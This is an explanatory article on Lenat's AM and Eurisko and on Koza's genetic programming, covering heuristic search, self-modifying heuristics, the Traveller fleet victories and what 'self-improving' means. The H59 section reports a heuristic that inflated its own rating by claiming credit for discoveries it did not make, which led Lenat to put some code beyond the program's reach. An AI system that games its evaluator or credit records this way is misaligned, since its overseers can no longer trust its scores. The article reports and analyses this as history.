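# Eurisko and genetic programming: early automated designers, self-improvement and why they levelled off

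## What were Eurisko and genetic programming, and in what sense could they improve themselves?

Eurisko was a computer program that searched for new designs and concepts and, in the same runs, for new rules to guide its own search. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built it at Stanford University between the late 1970s and the early 1980s. Genetic programming is a method for breeding computer programs through a process like natural selection. A computer generates a population of programs at random, scores each on a task, and makes the next generation mostly from the better ones. John Koza, also at Stanford, developed the method at scale from the late 1980s, and he and others have used it to design circuits, antennas and lenses as well as software.

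Before Eurisko, Lenat wrote AM (short for Automated Mathematician), a program that started from elementary set theory and arrived at arithmetic and the prime numbers. *EURISKO* (1983), his main paper on the later program, described its task as learning by discovery, which meant finding both new concepts in a field and new heuristics for working there. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that suggests, prunes or judges steps in a search without guaranteeing success. Lenat tried Eurisko in eight domains, including number theory, microchip design and a war game about fleets of spaceships. The war game, Traveller, made the program famous. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), by the journalist George Johnson, recounted that Eurisko's fleet won the game's national championship in 1981 and that a new fleet won again in 1982 under changed rules.

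Several researchers contributed to genetic programming. It extends the genetic algorithm, which John Holland described in a 1975 book and which typically breeds fixed-length strings of characters. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) credits earlier researchers who moved from strings towards programs, including Stephen F. Smith, who bred sets of if-then rules in 1980, and Nichael Cramer, who experimented with breeding programs in the mid-1980s. In his 1992 book, Koza claimed that virtually every problem in artificial intelligence and machine learning amounts to a search for a computer program, and that genetic programming can carry out the search. The method owes its reputation to patents. By Koza's count, research groups had used it to produce at least 76 results that he called human-competitive, meaning that each met at least one of eight published criteria,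 and 31 of these matched or infringed an existing patent or were patentable themselves.

### The loop of generate, evaluate and keep

Although different, both systems run the same loop. They generate a candidate, evaluate it, keep or discard it, and then generate new candidates from the ones they kept.

Suppose someone wants to bake a better loaf of bread. She changes one line on her recipe card, bakes the loaf, has her family score it out of ten, and keeps the new card if it beats the old one. Changing a line is her variation operator, a procedure that makes new candidates out of old ones. Her family is the evaluator, which scores each candidate. In automated design, the evaluator is usually a simulator, a test suite or a formula. Her search space is the set of all the cards she could write. With five ingredients and ten possible amounts of each, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible cards,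 and baking them all at one loaf a day would take about 274 years. Search spaces in engineering are much larger. Lenat estimated that a single Traveller ship had about 50 parameters with roughly 10 values each, which gives about 10⁵⁰ possible ships, without counting the ways to combine them into a fleet.

So the baker needs heuristics. Some generate candidates, such as "If the loaf is heavy, try the yeast before the salt." Others prune a region of the space without any tests, such as "Never use more water than flour." Others evaluate a candidate early, such as "A loaf that sinks in the oven will score badly." Lenat wanted a domain to have many heuristics of all three kinds. He thought an exact procedure could take over one or even two of these jobs, but if exact procedures existed for all three, a discovery program would have nothing left to do.

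The loop's success depends heavily on the hit rate, the share of new candidates that turn out to be useful. If making and testing a candidate takes time *c*, and a fraction *h* of candidates are useful, then finding each useful one takes *c*/*h* on average. In Lenat's microchip work, about one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device. He wrote that the task would not have suited the machines of the 1980s if the rate had been one in a billion, and that nobody would have needed a program if it had been one in five.

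The hit rate depends in turn on the representation, the language in which candidates are written, because it determines what a small change can do. Suppose the recipe card gives every ingredient in grams. Doubling the flour then produces a dry, hard loaf, because the amounts of water and yeast stay the same. Professional bakers write water, yeast and salt as percentages of the flour, and with only that change in notation, doubling the flour produces a larger batch of good dough.

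Random search also finds short designs much more often than long ones. In a language with ten symbols, a random three-symbol string matches a particular three-symbol design once in 1,000 tries on average, while a random six-symbol string matches a particular six-symbol design once in a million. Lenat concluded that a search with little knowledge of its domain can still find useful things often, provided they are short expressions in its language.

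### Four meanings of "self-improving"

People use "self-improving" to mean at least four different changes in this loop, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The weakest sense is *better designs*. The loaves get better, but on the thousandth day the baker is still changing one line of the recipe at a time. Every optimizer that works improves its designs, so we learn very little about an optimizer by calling it self-improving in this sense.

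The next is *better rules for finding designs*. After forty loaves, the baker notices that changing the yeast has often helped and changing the salt never has. She makes it a rule to vary the yeast and not the salt, and wastes fewer loaves. The improvement is in the searcher, in this case the baker, and it shows up as a higher hit rate.

She could also adopt *a better representation or evaluator*, say by switching to percentages or by holding a blind tasting instead of asking a polite family. Both define the search, since the representation determines which candidates are easy to reach and the evaluator determines which count as good. An evaluator can also limit what the search discovers, however good the search rules are. Lenat pointed out that a discovery program cannot get beyond the knowledge that went into its simulator. Given a simulator of Newtonian mechanics, it might come up with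 Newton's laws or Lagrange's reformulation of them, but never with Einstein's.

The most demanding meaning is *recursive gain*, in which an improvement in the designer makes its next improvement larger or easier to make. A good rule is not enough for this, since the yeast rule may cut the number of loaves per success from forty to ten without helping the baker find her second rule. A lesson such as "change one thing at a time and write down the result" helps her find every later rule faster, perhaps including better lessons of the same sort.

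Suppose the first rule takes 100 days to find. If each rule shortens the search for the next by a fifth, the searches take 100, 80, 64 days and so on, and the total for any number of rules stays below 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500 days. No real kitchen could keep that up, so something would have to break the series. If each search instead takes a fifth longer than the last, the searches take 100, 120, 144 days and so on, and progress slows even though every rule is a real improvement. A list of the rules would look the same in both cases, because they differ in the time or effort each successive improvement takes, or in its size.

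Loose uses of "self-improvement" conflate these meanings. Contributors to LessWrong, an online discussion forum, describe Eurisko as "one of the first recursively self-improving systems" because it was made up of self-modifying heuristics. A program that modifies its heuristics is searching for better rules, but the rules it finds may or may not make later ones easier to find. Only a record of the effort needed to find the later rules could show whether they do.

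### What each system attempted

Eurisko attempted all four. Its designs were the fleets and the circuits. To let the program improve its rules, Lenat stored heuristics in the same format as other concepts, so a heuristic that could generalize or specialize a mathematical concept could do the same to another heuristic. Eurisko could also change its representation. Its descriptions consisted of "slots", labelled fields that each hold one part of the description, and it could define new kinds of slot; Lenat put the average at one new kind for every seven new heuristics. He was more cautious about the evaluator. The program revised its ratings of concepts as results came in, but he eventually made a small core of code that its heuristics could not change.

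One of Eurisko's eight domains was the discovery of heuristics that help to discover heuristics, a direct attempt at recursive gain. Lenat also included the program's control loop, which picks the next task and the rules to apply to it, among the concepts Eurisko could modify, so that it could rewrite the loop itself. He reported that this "always resulted in bugs", which he blamed on the program's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning.

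Koza's standard method aimed only to produce better designs. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, by Koza and Poli, lists five things a person must supply before a run: the inputs and constants that programs may use, the functions that may combine them, the measure of fitness (the score that decides which programs breed), the control parameters such as population size, and the rule for stopping. The inputs, constants and functions define the search space, and the fitness measure specifies what the person wants. The computer then follows the same sequence of steps for every run and every problem, usually without human intervention.

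In their teaching example, the task is to find a program whose output equals x² + x + 1 for every x between −1 and 1. The programs are built from x, constants between about −5 and 5, and the four operations of arithmetic. The first generation is random, and nearly all of its programs fit badly. Copying the fitter programs, swapping parts between them (crossover) and replacing parts at random (mutation) bring the population closer to the target curve over the generations. The formula improves, but the procedures for selection, crossover and mutation do not change, and the next problem typically begins from random programs again.

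Some extensions are less clear-cut. Koza and Poli describe "architecture-altering" operations, which can change the structure of a program during the run. This comes close to changing the representation, because it alters the form a candidate can take, but a person still writes the set of operations. Koza also described the "ontogenetic programming" of Lee Spector and Kilian Stoffel (1996), who included self-modification functions among a program's ingredients so that it could rewrite itself while it ran. Such a program does modify itself, but the procedure that breeds it stays as Spector and Stoffel wrote it.

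### Sources and dates

The evidence on genetic programming is much stronger than the evidence on Eurisko. Many research groups have used genetic programming and published their work. For four decades, nearly everything outsiders knew about Eurisko came from Lenat's own papers and interviews. He kept the source code largely to himself and later said he had not kept a copy.

That changed in late 2023, when a programmer known as White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, reported finding the code. Lenat had printed the names of AM's files in his doctoral thesis. A search for those names led to SAILDART, a public archive of old Stanford files, which held the code for both AM and Eurisko, along with some material on Traveller. A password had protected the files until Lenat's death that August. Eurisko now runs again on Medley, a revival of the Lisp programming environment for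 which he wrote it, according to the Medley Interlisp Project's *2024 Medley Interlisp Annual Report*. Historians can therefore check what the program contained. Repeating its results is harder, because the fleet search alone had used some 1,300 hours of processor time by 1982, and Lenat removed weak heuristics by hand along the way.

The dates of Koza's books in the following timeline come from Langdon, in *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for John Koza*.

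| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Holland publishes *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* | Koza |
| 1976 | AM earns Lenat his doctorate; he conceives Eurisko | Johnson; Lenat |
| 1981, 1982 | Eurisko's fleets win the Traveller championship | Lenat |
| 1982–83 | Lenat publishes the main papers on heuristics and Eurisko | Lenat |
| 1992 | Koza, *Genetic Programming*, on breeding programs by natural selection | Langdon |
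| 1994 | Koza, *Genetic Programming II*, on reusable subprograms | Langdon |
| 1999 | Koza and colleagues, *Genetic Programming III*, on invention | Langdon |
| 2003 | Koza and colleagues, *Genetic Programming IV*, on "routine" human-competitive results | Langdon |
| 2023 | White_Flame reports the recovery of the AM and Eurisko source code | White_Flame |
| 2024 | Eurisko runs again, on Medley | Medley Interlisp Project |

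## How did Eurisko come to change its own heuristics?

Lenat built Eurisko because AM, his earlier program, stopped finding useful things. AM explored mathematics with heuristics that Lenat had written by hand, and it could not revise them or add new ones. It did well for its first couple of hundred concepts and then produced mostly junk. Lenat concluded that a program needs new heuristics when it moves into a new area, so he tried to get a program to find heuristics the way AM had found mathematical concepts. The obvious approach failed for years, and the reason it failed shaped Eurisko's design.

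### How AM worked

AM began with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, none of which was a number. They included kinds of object, such as sets, lists and bags (collections that can hold the same item twice), and operations, such as taking the union of two sets. AM kept a record for each concept, with about 20 labelled fields such as Definition, Examples, Generalizations and Conjectures. Lenat supplied the definition and left most of the other fields blank. AM also had 250 heuristics according to Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), or 243 according to his later papers.

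AM had more than 100 concepts with about 20 fields each, which made some 2,000 blanks, and filling each blank was a task. The program kept an agenda of tasks with the reasons for doing each one, and worked next on the task with the best reasons. To carry out a task, it looked up the relevant heuristics and applied them. A heuristic could fill in a blank, add a task to the agenda or create a new concept. Each new concept had its own blanks, so the agenda grew as AM worked.

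AM could find the rules for a task without checking every rule it had. Lenat (1981), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, explained that he had attached each rule to the most general concept it applied to. For a task about composition (applying one function to the result of another), AM gathered the rules attached to composition, then those attached to the more general concept of an operation, and so on up to "anything".

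### From equal sets to prime numbers

AM's discovery of numbers began with a task to find examples of equal sets. One heuristic made AM draw random pairs of sets and test whether they were equal. Random sets are rarely equal, so AM found a few examples and hundreds of non-examples. Under another heuristic, if a predicate (a test that returns True or False) rarely returns True, AM should define a similar but more general one. AM therefore put "fill in generalizations of Set-Equality" on its agenda.

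When that task came up, a heuristic edited the definition of Set-Equality. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, sets out the original test roughly as follows:

1. If both sets are empty, return True.
2. Choose an element of the first set. If there is none, return False.
3. Check that the element is also in the second set. If not, return False.
4. Remove it from both sets.
5. Go back to step 1.

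AM deleted step 3 and changed step 4 to remove an arbitrary element from each set. The sets {a, b, c} and {x, y, z} fail the original test because a is not in the second set, but they pass the new one because both run out after three rounds. The sets {a, b} and {x, y, z} still fail, because one runs out first. AM now had a test for whether two sets have the same number of elements, which led it to cardinality (the size of a set) and then to the natural numbers. A different edit to the same definition produced a test for whether two structures have the same first element, which AM's records list as a bad example of generalizing.

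AM went on from numbers to arithmetic. In one run it defined multiplication in four different ways, one of which was repeated addition. One of its heuristics was to look at the inverse of an interesting function, and this led it from multiplication to "divisors of", the function that lists the numbers dividing a given number. AM then used another heuristic, which was to study the inputs for which an interesting function gives extreme outputs. A very short list of divisors is an extreme output, so AM defined the sets of numbers with one divisor, with exactly two (the primes) and with three.

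AM also looked at numbers with three divisors and found 4, 9, 25 and 49. Using a heuristic, it picked 9 as a typical case and listed its properties. Nine is odd, a perfect square, and one more than a power of 2. Only the second property held for the other three numbers, so AM conjectured that every number with three divisors is a perfect square. The square roots, 2, 3, 5 and 7, are primes. Lenat was willing to say that a program had discovered primes once it had both the definition and a surprising conjecture about them. AM did not prove the conjecture, and Lenat had not designed it to prove anything.

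Lenat accepted that the heuristics must in some sense encode the discoveries they led to, but said he had not knowingly put those discoveries there. He said that he had written down nearly all the heuristics before writing any code, and had ruled out any that could help in only one situation. He estimated that a typical heuristic played a part in several hundred discoveries.

### Why AM ran dry

Of the first 200 concepts AM defined, Lenat counted 125 (62.5%) as acceptable, though elsewhere in the same report he said "about half". Of the next 300, only 29 were acceptable, just under 10%. A concept was acceptable if mathematicians already had a name for it and AM had found a nontrivial conjecture about it, so the figures measure rediscovery. The failures included the concept of a number that is both odd and even.

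Lenat first blamed the heuristics, which all came from set theory. When AM worked on twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2), it found no rules attached to them, or to primes, divisors, multiplication or addition. It had to go back to the union of sets to find any. To test this diagnosis, Lenat himself wrote a new rule for AM that treats a conjecture about a concept as more promising if it involves the operations used to define that concept. For primes, this favours conjectures about multiplication over those about addition. When Lenat restarted AM with this rule, it found 27 of the 29 good concepts and produced 220 poor ones instead of 271. The hit rate rose from about 9% to 11%.

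Lenat inferred that AM would have needed a few tens of new heuristics to keep up its original rate. The experiment gives only weak support for that number, because one rule raised the rate by a point or two, and a few tens of rules would restore it to 62.5% only if their gains added up. In the same report, he warned that gains often don't add up, because two heuristics may lead to the same result.

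By 1983 he had a second explanation, which concerned the language in which AM wrote its concepts. AM defined each concept by a short program in Lisp, the programming language in which Lenat worked. The program returned True for anything that fell under the concept. In simplified form, the definition of a set of sets was:

`(AND (Set? s) (EVERY s Set?))`

In words, s is a set, and every element of s is a set. To generalize this, AM could replace Set with List:

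`(AND (List? s) (EVERY s List?))`

The new program tests for lists of lists, which is a sensible concept, but AM made the change without any information about whether the result would be sensible. It treated the new code as defining something similar to sets of sets but more general, and searched for examples later.

Lenat argued that edits like this worked because Lisp and mathematics are closely related. Many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, and a small change to one of those lines often produces another useful idea. On this view, AM had really been exploring a space of "small Lisp predicates", and its success looked "much more like a fluke". He credited John McCarthy, who designed Lisp, and the logician Alonzo Church.

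The same argument explains AM's decline. AM built new concepts out of old ones, so its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Lenat observed that most small changes to a program of that length either do nothing or cause a disaster. AM's editing operations had not changed, but they now rarely produced anything meaningful.

The explanation fits the facts, but Lenat worked it out from those same facts after the event. He therefore called his reasoning "admittedly circular" and said that only work in new domains could test it. Others have since challenged the explanation. Lenat saw four possible remedies for AM: new editing operations, new heuristics, a new set of slots that would make definitions short again, or a human partner. By 1983 he thought the last two were the most powerful, but in 1976 he had set out to find new heuristics, and he did not consider changing the slots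 until 1979.

### The case for searching among heuristics

Lenat had a theoretical reason to expect that a program could search for heuristics. He described heuristics as "compiled hindsight", rules that would have saved time if we had known them earlier. They help with the future only if the world is fairly continuous, so that an action that suits one situation also suits similar situations, and similar actions also suit the first situation. He called this continuity a useful fiction. If it holds well enough, a small change to a good heuristic should often give another good heuristic, just as a small change to a good concept had given AM another good concept.

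Lenat also described how such a program might keep going. It would look for new concepts until the hit rate fell, then look for new heuristics and use them to find more concepts. It would repeat this cycle until new heuristics also became hard to find. The program would then look for a new representation, which Lenat relied on to revive the search for heuristics.

### Units, slots and Worth

Eurisko stored everything it worked with in units, each describing one thing in its slots. The unit for set union, for example, had an IsA slot listing the classes it belonged to and a Worth slot containing the number 650. Each kind of slot also had its own unit. The unit for IsA had a Worth of 600, a creation date in April 1979 and an entry naming Examples as its inverse, so whenever Eurisko added X to the IsA slot of Y, it also added Y to the Examples slot of X. Because kinds of slot were units, Eurisko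 could create and revise them in the same way as any other concept.

Many units had two ratings, Worth and MyWorth. Worth ran from 0 to 1000. In the unit Lenat published for a type of gun in the Traveller game, Worth was 100 because ships that carried the gun kept losing simulated battles. MyWorth, which measured how useful the unit had been to Eurisko as something to work on, was 400. It had started at 500 and dropped after Eurisko spent time looking for analogies between the gun and other weapons and found little of use. MyWorth reflected, among other things, how much processor time a unit had wasted and how often changes to it had proved useful.

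Each heuristic was also a unit. The table shows part of the heuristic that turned set equality into "same length", as Lenat presented it in 1981.

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| If potentially relevant | The task just finished dealt with a predicate P |
| If truly relevant | P returns True less than 5% as often as an average predicate |
| If resources available | At least 10 seconds of processor time |
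| Then add task | Fill in generalizations of P |
| Then modify slots | Lower the Worth of P by 10% and raise that of its generalizations by 20% |
| Worth | 600 |
| History | One good example, one bad; 9.4 seconds per use on average |

Since a heuristic had a Worth slot and a history like any other unit, other heuristics could work on it. One rule lowered the Worth of anything whose use had always produced numerous, worthless results. The same rule could demote an operation such as composition or a heuristic such as drawing a diagram, so Eurisko needed no separate class of rules about rules.

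Later, Eurisko defined such a class anyway, and it kept the distinction because running these rules on other rules took much longer than running them on ordinary concepts. In hindsight, Lenat thought this was clearly because a program may have to create and test a dozen concepts with a heuristic to test it, which takes roughly ten times as much effort as testing one concept. If the same share of candidates turn out to be useful, finding a useful heuristic therefore takes about ten times as much effort as finding a useful concept.

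### Topics, tasks and rules

AM had one agenda, while Eurisko had one for each topic. A topic is a broad field, such as number theory or games. A task is a smaller job within it, such as finding examples of prime palindromes, and a rule is a single heuristic that might help with the task. Eurisko ran three nested loops. The outer loop picked a topic and stayed with it for minutes or, rarely, days of processor time. The middle loop picked tasks from that topic's agenda, and the inner loop picked rules for the current task. Each loop selected something, carried it out, then recorded what happened.

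Lenat separated the agendas because research in any field has dull stretches between discoveries. A program that left a topic at the first lull would make only superficial discoveries in many fields.

Before starting the top task on its agenda, Eurisko recalculated the task's rating, because the reasons for a task go out of date. If the new rating was lower than the second task's, Eurisko put the task back and repeated the check with the new top task. After finishing a task, it recorded how many rules had succeeded and how much time they had used. If a task failed, Eurisko put it back on the agenda along with new tasks that might make it possible, and raised the original task's priority if these succeeded.

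### From sixty lines to three

The first attempts at finding heuristics used almost none of this. From 1976, Lenat let AM-style heuristics apply to one another, and "time after time, the results were terrible". Most of the new rules were useless, and many were worse than useless. Each heuristic was nominally a unit, but two slots, If and Then, held nearly all of its content, and in many heuristics one of these slots contained more than a page of Lisp. The editing operations had already been failing on AM's definitions, which were only half a page long. Lisp also didn't fit heuristics as naturally as it fit mathematics.

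Over several years, Lenat split the general If and Then slots into more specific ones. He noticed, for example, that many heuristics printed a message at the end, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing commands there from all the Then slots. The commands could be shorter in the new slot because its definition covered what they had in common. He did the same for other kinds of test and action until no general If or Then slot remained. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3.

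With three-line pieces, the old operations began to work well again, because the code in each slot was short and of a known type. An entry in the slot for defining new concepts, for instance, always consisted of commands that create units and fill them in, and it was expected to take about ten seconds per unit. Such an entry is much easier to change sensibly than an arbitrary line of a program about which nothing is known.

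This was a change of representation, the third remedy on Lenat's list, and people made most of the changes. Lenat wrote that the new language came to suit heuristics "partly by design and partly by evolution". Eurisko did learn to propose slots itself. One of its rules was to divide any kind of slot that got unusually full into more specialized kinds. In one experiment, Eurisko started with all its examples of a concept in one large slot instead of separate slots for typical, extreme and borderline examples. The rule led it to divide the slot, so it could at least restore a division that people had removed.

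A good set of slots could reduce a heuristic to a single entry. Eurisko recorded in one slot which concepts it had used to define a given concept, and in another which concepts appeared in good conjectures about it. For primes, "divisors of" was in both. Several other concepts had the same overlap, so a heuristic that looks for overlaps added a link between the two slots, which made Eurisko expect anything in the first to turn up in the second. The link works as a rule to look for conjectures that connect X and Y after defining X in terms of Y. It would have directed AM towards the unique factorization of numbers into primes and away from Goldbach's conjecture, which concerns sums of primes. Lenat had once given AM nearly the same rule by hand. He also chose this example because AM had lacked the rule, so he knew what he hoped to see.

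### Heuristics applied to themselves

One of Eurisko's heuristics was that anything sometimes useful but always resource-intensive is worth specializing. The heuristic itself fit this description, and Lenat reported that Eurisko applied the rule to itself and produced some more efficient and more useful special cases.

Lenat published counts for a closely related rule, which recommends specializing anything whose results are only occasionally useful. The rule's own results were only occasionally useful, so Eurisko applied it to itself and produced 298 variants. Lenat then restarted Eurisko with the four new heuristics that it had given the highest Worth in the first run. Two restricted which slots to specialize, one prohibited a certain kind of edit, and one removed near-duplicates. The processor times in the table are for each entire run.

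| Variants of the rule | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| More specialized and potentially useful | 2 | 2 |
| Looked more specialized but were not | 4 | 4 |
| Applied less often and did the same thing | 180 | 9 |
| Too specialized ever to apply | 107 | 20 |
| Wrong and harmful | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 298 | 39 |
| Processor time (minutes) | 34 | 9 |

The hit rate rose from 0.7% to 5%, and the work took about a quarter of the time. Eurisko had itself written better rules for finding rules. However, the second run repeated the task that had produced the four rules, and a new task would have been a harder test. The number of useful variants also stayed at two, so the gain came entirely from wasting less effort. Most of the harmful variants survived, and Lenat had to write four more rules by hand to block them. To test for recursive gain, he would have needed to start a third run with the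 best rules from the second and check whether the saving kept growing.

The 180 variants that did nothing new are an instance of what Lenat called the shallow-tree problem. He, Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe had arranged AM's 243 heuristics in a tree 12 levels deep, with the most general at the top. But most of the specific rules were no more powerful than the general rules above them, and the three men replaced the whole tree with fewer than 50 rules on four levels. Lenat's example was a rule for hitting a faulty overhead projector, which adds nothing to the rule for hitting a faulty device. A rule for where to hit one particular model does add something, because it contains new knowledge.

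He described the finding as a severe blow to anyone hoping to create heuristics by specialization. But he added that a special case with no more power than the general rule might still be useful because it was faster or clearer. He also came to favour analogy as a source of new heuristics.

Specialization sometimes worked very well. A heuristic called R26 looked for concepts in which a normally unimportant slot held something unusually interesting, and created a variant that gave this content a more prominent place. R26 was extremely slow. When Eurisko applied R26 to R26 itself, the normally unimportant slot was the one about having enough time, and the variant moved that condition into the first test of whether the rule was relevant. The variant's Worth rose as the original's fell, and Eurisko eventually archived the original. Lenat noted that the variant could work on other heuristics,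 as the original had.

Other successes were rediscoveries. A very general rule about slots of the same type led Eurisko to the heuristic of giving a function the same input twice, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. It is an excellent heuristic, but AM already had it in the 1970s.

### H12 and the lesson about AND

Eurisko could also learn from a bad edit. Lenat described one made to a heuristic called H12. H12 had often been successful, and another rule recommended generalizing anything with such a record, so Eurisko created a task to generalize it. One of H12's slots held a quick first check of whether the heuristic might be relevant, made up of several conditions joined by AND. A heuristic changed the AND to OR.

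The new version passed the first check much more often, because it now needed to meet only one of the conditions. But a second slot held a stricter test of relevance, which rejected all the extra cases. So the new heuristic did nothing that H12 had not done, and its first check was not noticeably faster. Eurisko deleted it and then wrote several rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in an If slot. The others, which were broader, were never to generalize that first slot in a heuristic and never to change the main connective in any slot.

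Most of these rules were bound to be too sweeping, so Eurisko applied each one only some of the time and recorded how it performed. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent. This improved how Eurisko changed its heuristics, but only by no longer making one kind of change.

The 1981 report has a similar story, but in it Eurisko replaced the AND with an instruction that kept only the first condition. The altered rule applied when it should not have and flooded the program with new tasks and concepts until another heuristic caught it. The resulting rule was also broader, and prohibited replacing AND with anything in an If part. Lenat included it among the four heuristics for the second run in the table above. He may have been describing two separate events, or one event that changed in the retelling.

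### H59 and the protected code

H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, quickly reached a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but at first they could not see why it was so good. After watching it closely, they found that whenever a new conjecture had a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko rewarded heuristics for the discoveries they were involved in, so H59 was rewarded for discoveries it had not helped to make. In the 1981 version of the story, an unnamed heuristic went through all the new concepts and added its name to the valuable ones just before Eurisko assigned credit.

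The problem was hard to fix because the heuristics could change all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually put a small amount of code in a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the system could not modify, although he had wanted a program that could change any part of itself. With H59, he found that a search that can alter its own evaluator may raise its scores by doing that instead of finding better candidates.

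Other new heuristics did damage without gaining any credit. One was a rule that all machine-created heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. It was itself machine-created, and by luck Eurisko deleted it among the first. In long runs, Eurisko also produced heuristics whose effects made them immediately apply again, which trapped the program in a loop. Lenat wrote in 1981 that much of his current work went into detecting and escaping these loops.

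### The failed changes to the control code

Eurisko never managed to improve its three loops, which Lenat had also written as units. Every change it made to them caused bugs.

Describing the loops in units did have other benefits. Eurisko could explain to a user why it was running a particular function. It could detect when a heuristic's quick first check took longer than the thorough one that followed, which happened many times with rules that other heuristics had written. It could also use its records of how long each function normally took to detect when it might be stuck in a loop.

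Small pieces and sensible slots had made heuristics editable, but they were evidently not enough to do the same for the control code. Lenat blamed the program's poor grasp of programming. Another likely reason is that a bad change to the control loops can disable the process that would have detected it, whereas a bad heuristic can run for a while, lose Worth and disappear, as H12's variant did, because the loops around it still work.

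## How did Eurisko win the Traveller fleet tournaments?

Traveller, the game that made Eurisko famous, is a science-fiction game from Game Designers' Workshop. In its tournament version, Trillion Credit Squadron, each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. More than 100 pages of rules set out the costs and limits. A player designs ships, for instance by trading speed for thicker armour, and combines up to 100 of them into a fleet. The fleet must meet further conditions, such as being able to collect its own fuel.

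Players decide little during a battle beyond which ships to put in the front line, which to hold in reserve and which enemy ships to fire at, so the fleet designs largely determine the winner. Lenat gave this and the thickness of the rulebooks as reasons for choosing the game. The game's designers had already analysed it with linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best mix of quantities under fixed limits, and concluded that the best fleet had about 20 enormous ships. Most tournament players entered something similar.

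### Setting up the game

Lenat added 146 units to Eurisko by hand to describe the game. Each took about half a page and covered one concept, such as agility, fuel damage or a type of gun. Two of the units he published are dated 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament. He also wrote three heuristics for managing simulated battles. They could end a battle early, with a win if one side's advantage kept growing or a draw if neither side's strength changed for several rounds.

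Eurisko started from a fleet supplied by Lenat, which was close to the one the game's designers favoured. The fleet had 20 large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one huge gun. Eurisko could change features such as the number of ships, their size and their weapons. It used the game's rules to discard illegal fleets before simulating them.

Eurisko started simulating battles in the same way that AM started its work on equal sets. The unit for playing a Traveller battle had no examples, so a general heuristic added the task of finding some. To produce an example, Eurisko had to design fleets and simulate a battle between them, which took 2 to 30 minutes. Johnson put the total before the first tournament at about 10,000 battles. One computer running 12 hours a night from 4 June could have run that many only if nearly every battle had taken about two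 minutes, but Lenat used more than one computer on some nights.

### From battles to design rules

At first Eurisko changed its fleets at random. After each battle, it compared the two fleets and wrote several rules, any of which would have favoured the winner. If the winning fleet had thicker armour and smaller ships, for example, the rules might be "more armour is better" and "smaller ships are better". Eurisko checked these rules against its records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated more battles. When fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, Eurisko kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth somewhat, and tried a very different design next.

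The surviving rules limited the changes Eurisko made to later fleets. Agility gradually fell as armour grew heavier, and many small missile weapons replaced the big guns. Eurisko did not always find the right explanation. Energy guns did badly mainly because a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them. They also cannot hit at long range, and from their failure Eurisko derived a rule against having many weapons of a type that cannot hit anything at one of the game's two ranges. Lenat still thought it was a good rule.

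The most general rule to come out of these runs was the "nearly extreme" heuristic. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons (1982), in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, gave it in roughly this form:

- **If** you are designing a ship or fleet for this game and are changing the value of a parameter,
- **then** change it to a value that is nearly, but not quite, extreme.

If such a rule limited Eurisko to the second-lowest and second-highest value of each of a ship's 50 parameters, the number of possible ships would fall from roughly 10⁵⁰ to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. That is still far too many to test, but rules such as "more armour is better" also indicated which of the two values to try.

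### The 1981 fleet

The publisher's magazine, the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, printed the winning fleet, and collins355 posted a copy on a games forum in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*. The roles in the table come partly from Lenat's description and partly from players who worked them out from the designs.

| Class | Number | Tons each | Price each (billion credits) | Role |
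|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 13.0 | Heavily armoured missile ship |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 17.6 | Probably a tanker |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 22.3 | Killing large ships with a single big gun |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 27.8 | Killing small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 0.9 | "Lifeboat", almost impossible to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0.1 | Unclear |

At these prices the fleet costs about 1.23 trillion credits, well over the budget. The tournament's directors accepted it, so the list probably leaves out a discount, perhaps for building many ships to one design.

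Several features of the fleet fit the "nearly extreme" heuristic. It had 96 ships out of a possible 100, and its main ships had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum. These ships were small only by tournament standards. An opponent who spread a trillion credits over 20 ships could spend 50 billion on each, about four times the price of a Eurisko-class ship. Eurisko-class hulls were hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap under the rules.

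Each main ship also carried a single laser among its 50 or so weapon batteries. Lenat explained that the laser, which was not useful in combat, was there to absorb damage. Players later suspected the same thing. In a 1995 mailing-list discussion collected in *HG Starships* (Munn, Clark and colleagues), Hans Rancke-Madsen pointed out that the rules let the defender choose which system in a category a hit destroyed, so the defender could lose a useless weapon instead of a useful one.

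The list also shows that every class in the first year's fleet had armour, and that the main class had a lot of it and only small weapons. Lenat's 1983 paper describes the fleet the same way. But Gladwell (2009), in *How David Beats Goliath*, quoted Lenat's recollection that these ships had powerful weapons "but absolutely no defense and no mobility". Lenat had probably mixed up the two years' fleets when he talked to Gladwell decades later, since his 1983 paper describes the next year's ships as unarmoured.

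### Why 96 ships beat 20

Lenat gave the numbers for a typical tournament battle against a conventional fleet, but he did not separate the third exchange of fire from the fourth.

| After exchange | Conventional ships left | Eurisko's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |
| 5 | 0 | Not given |

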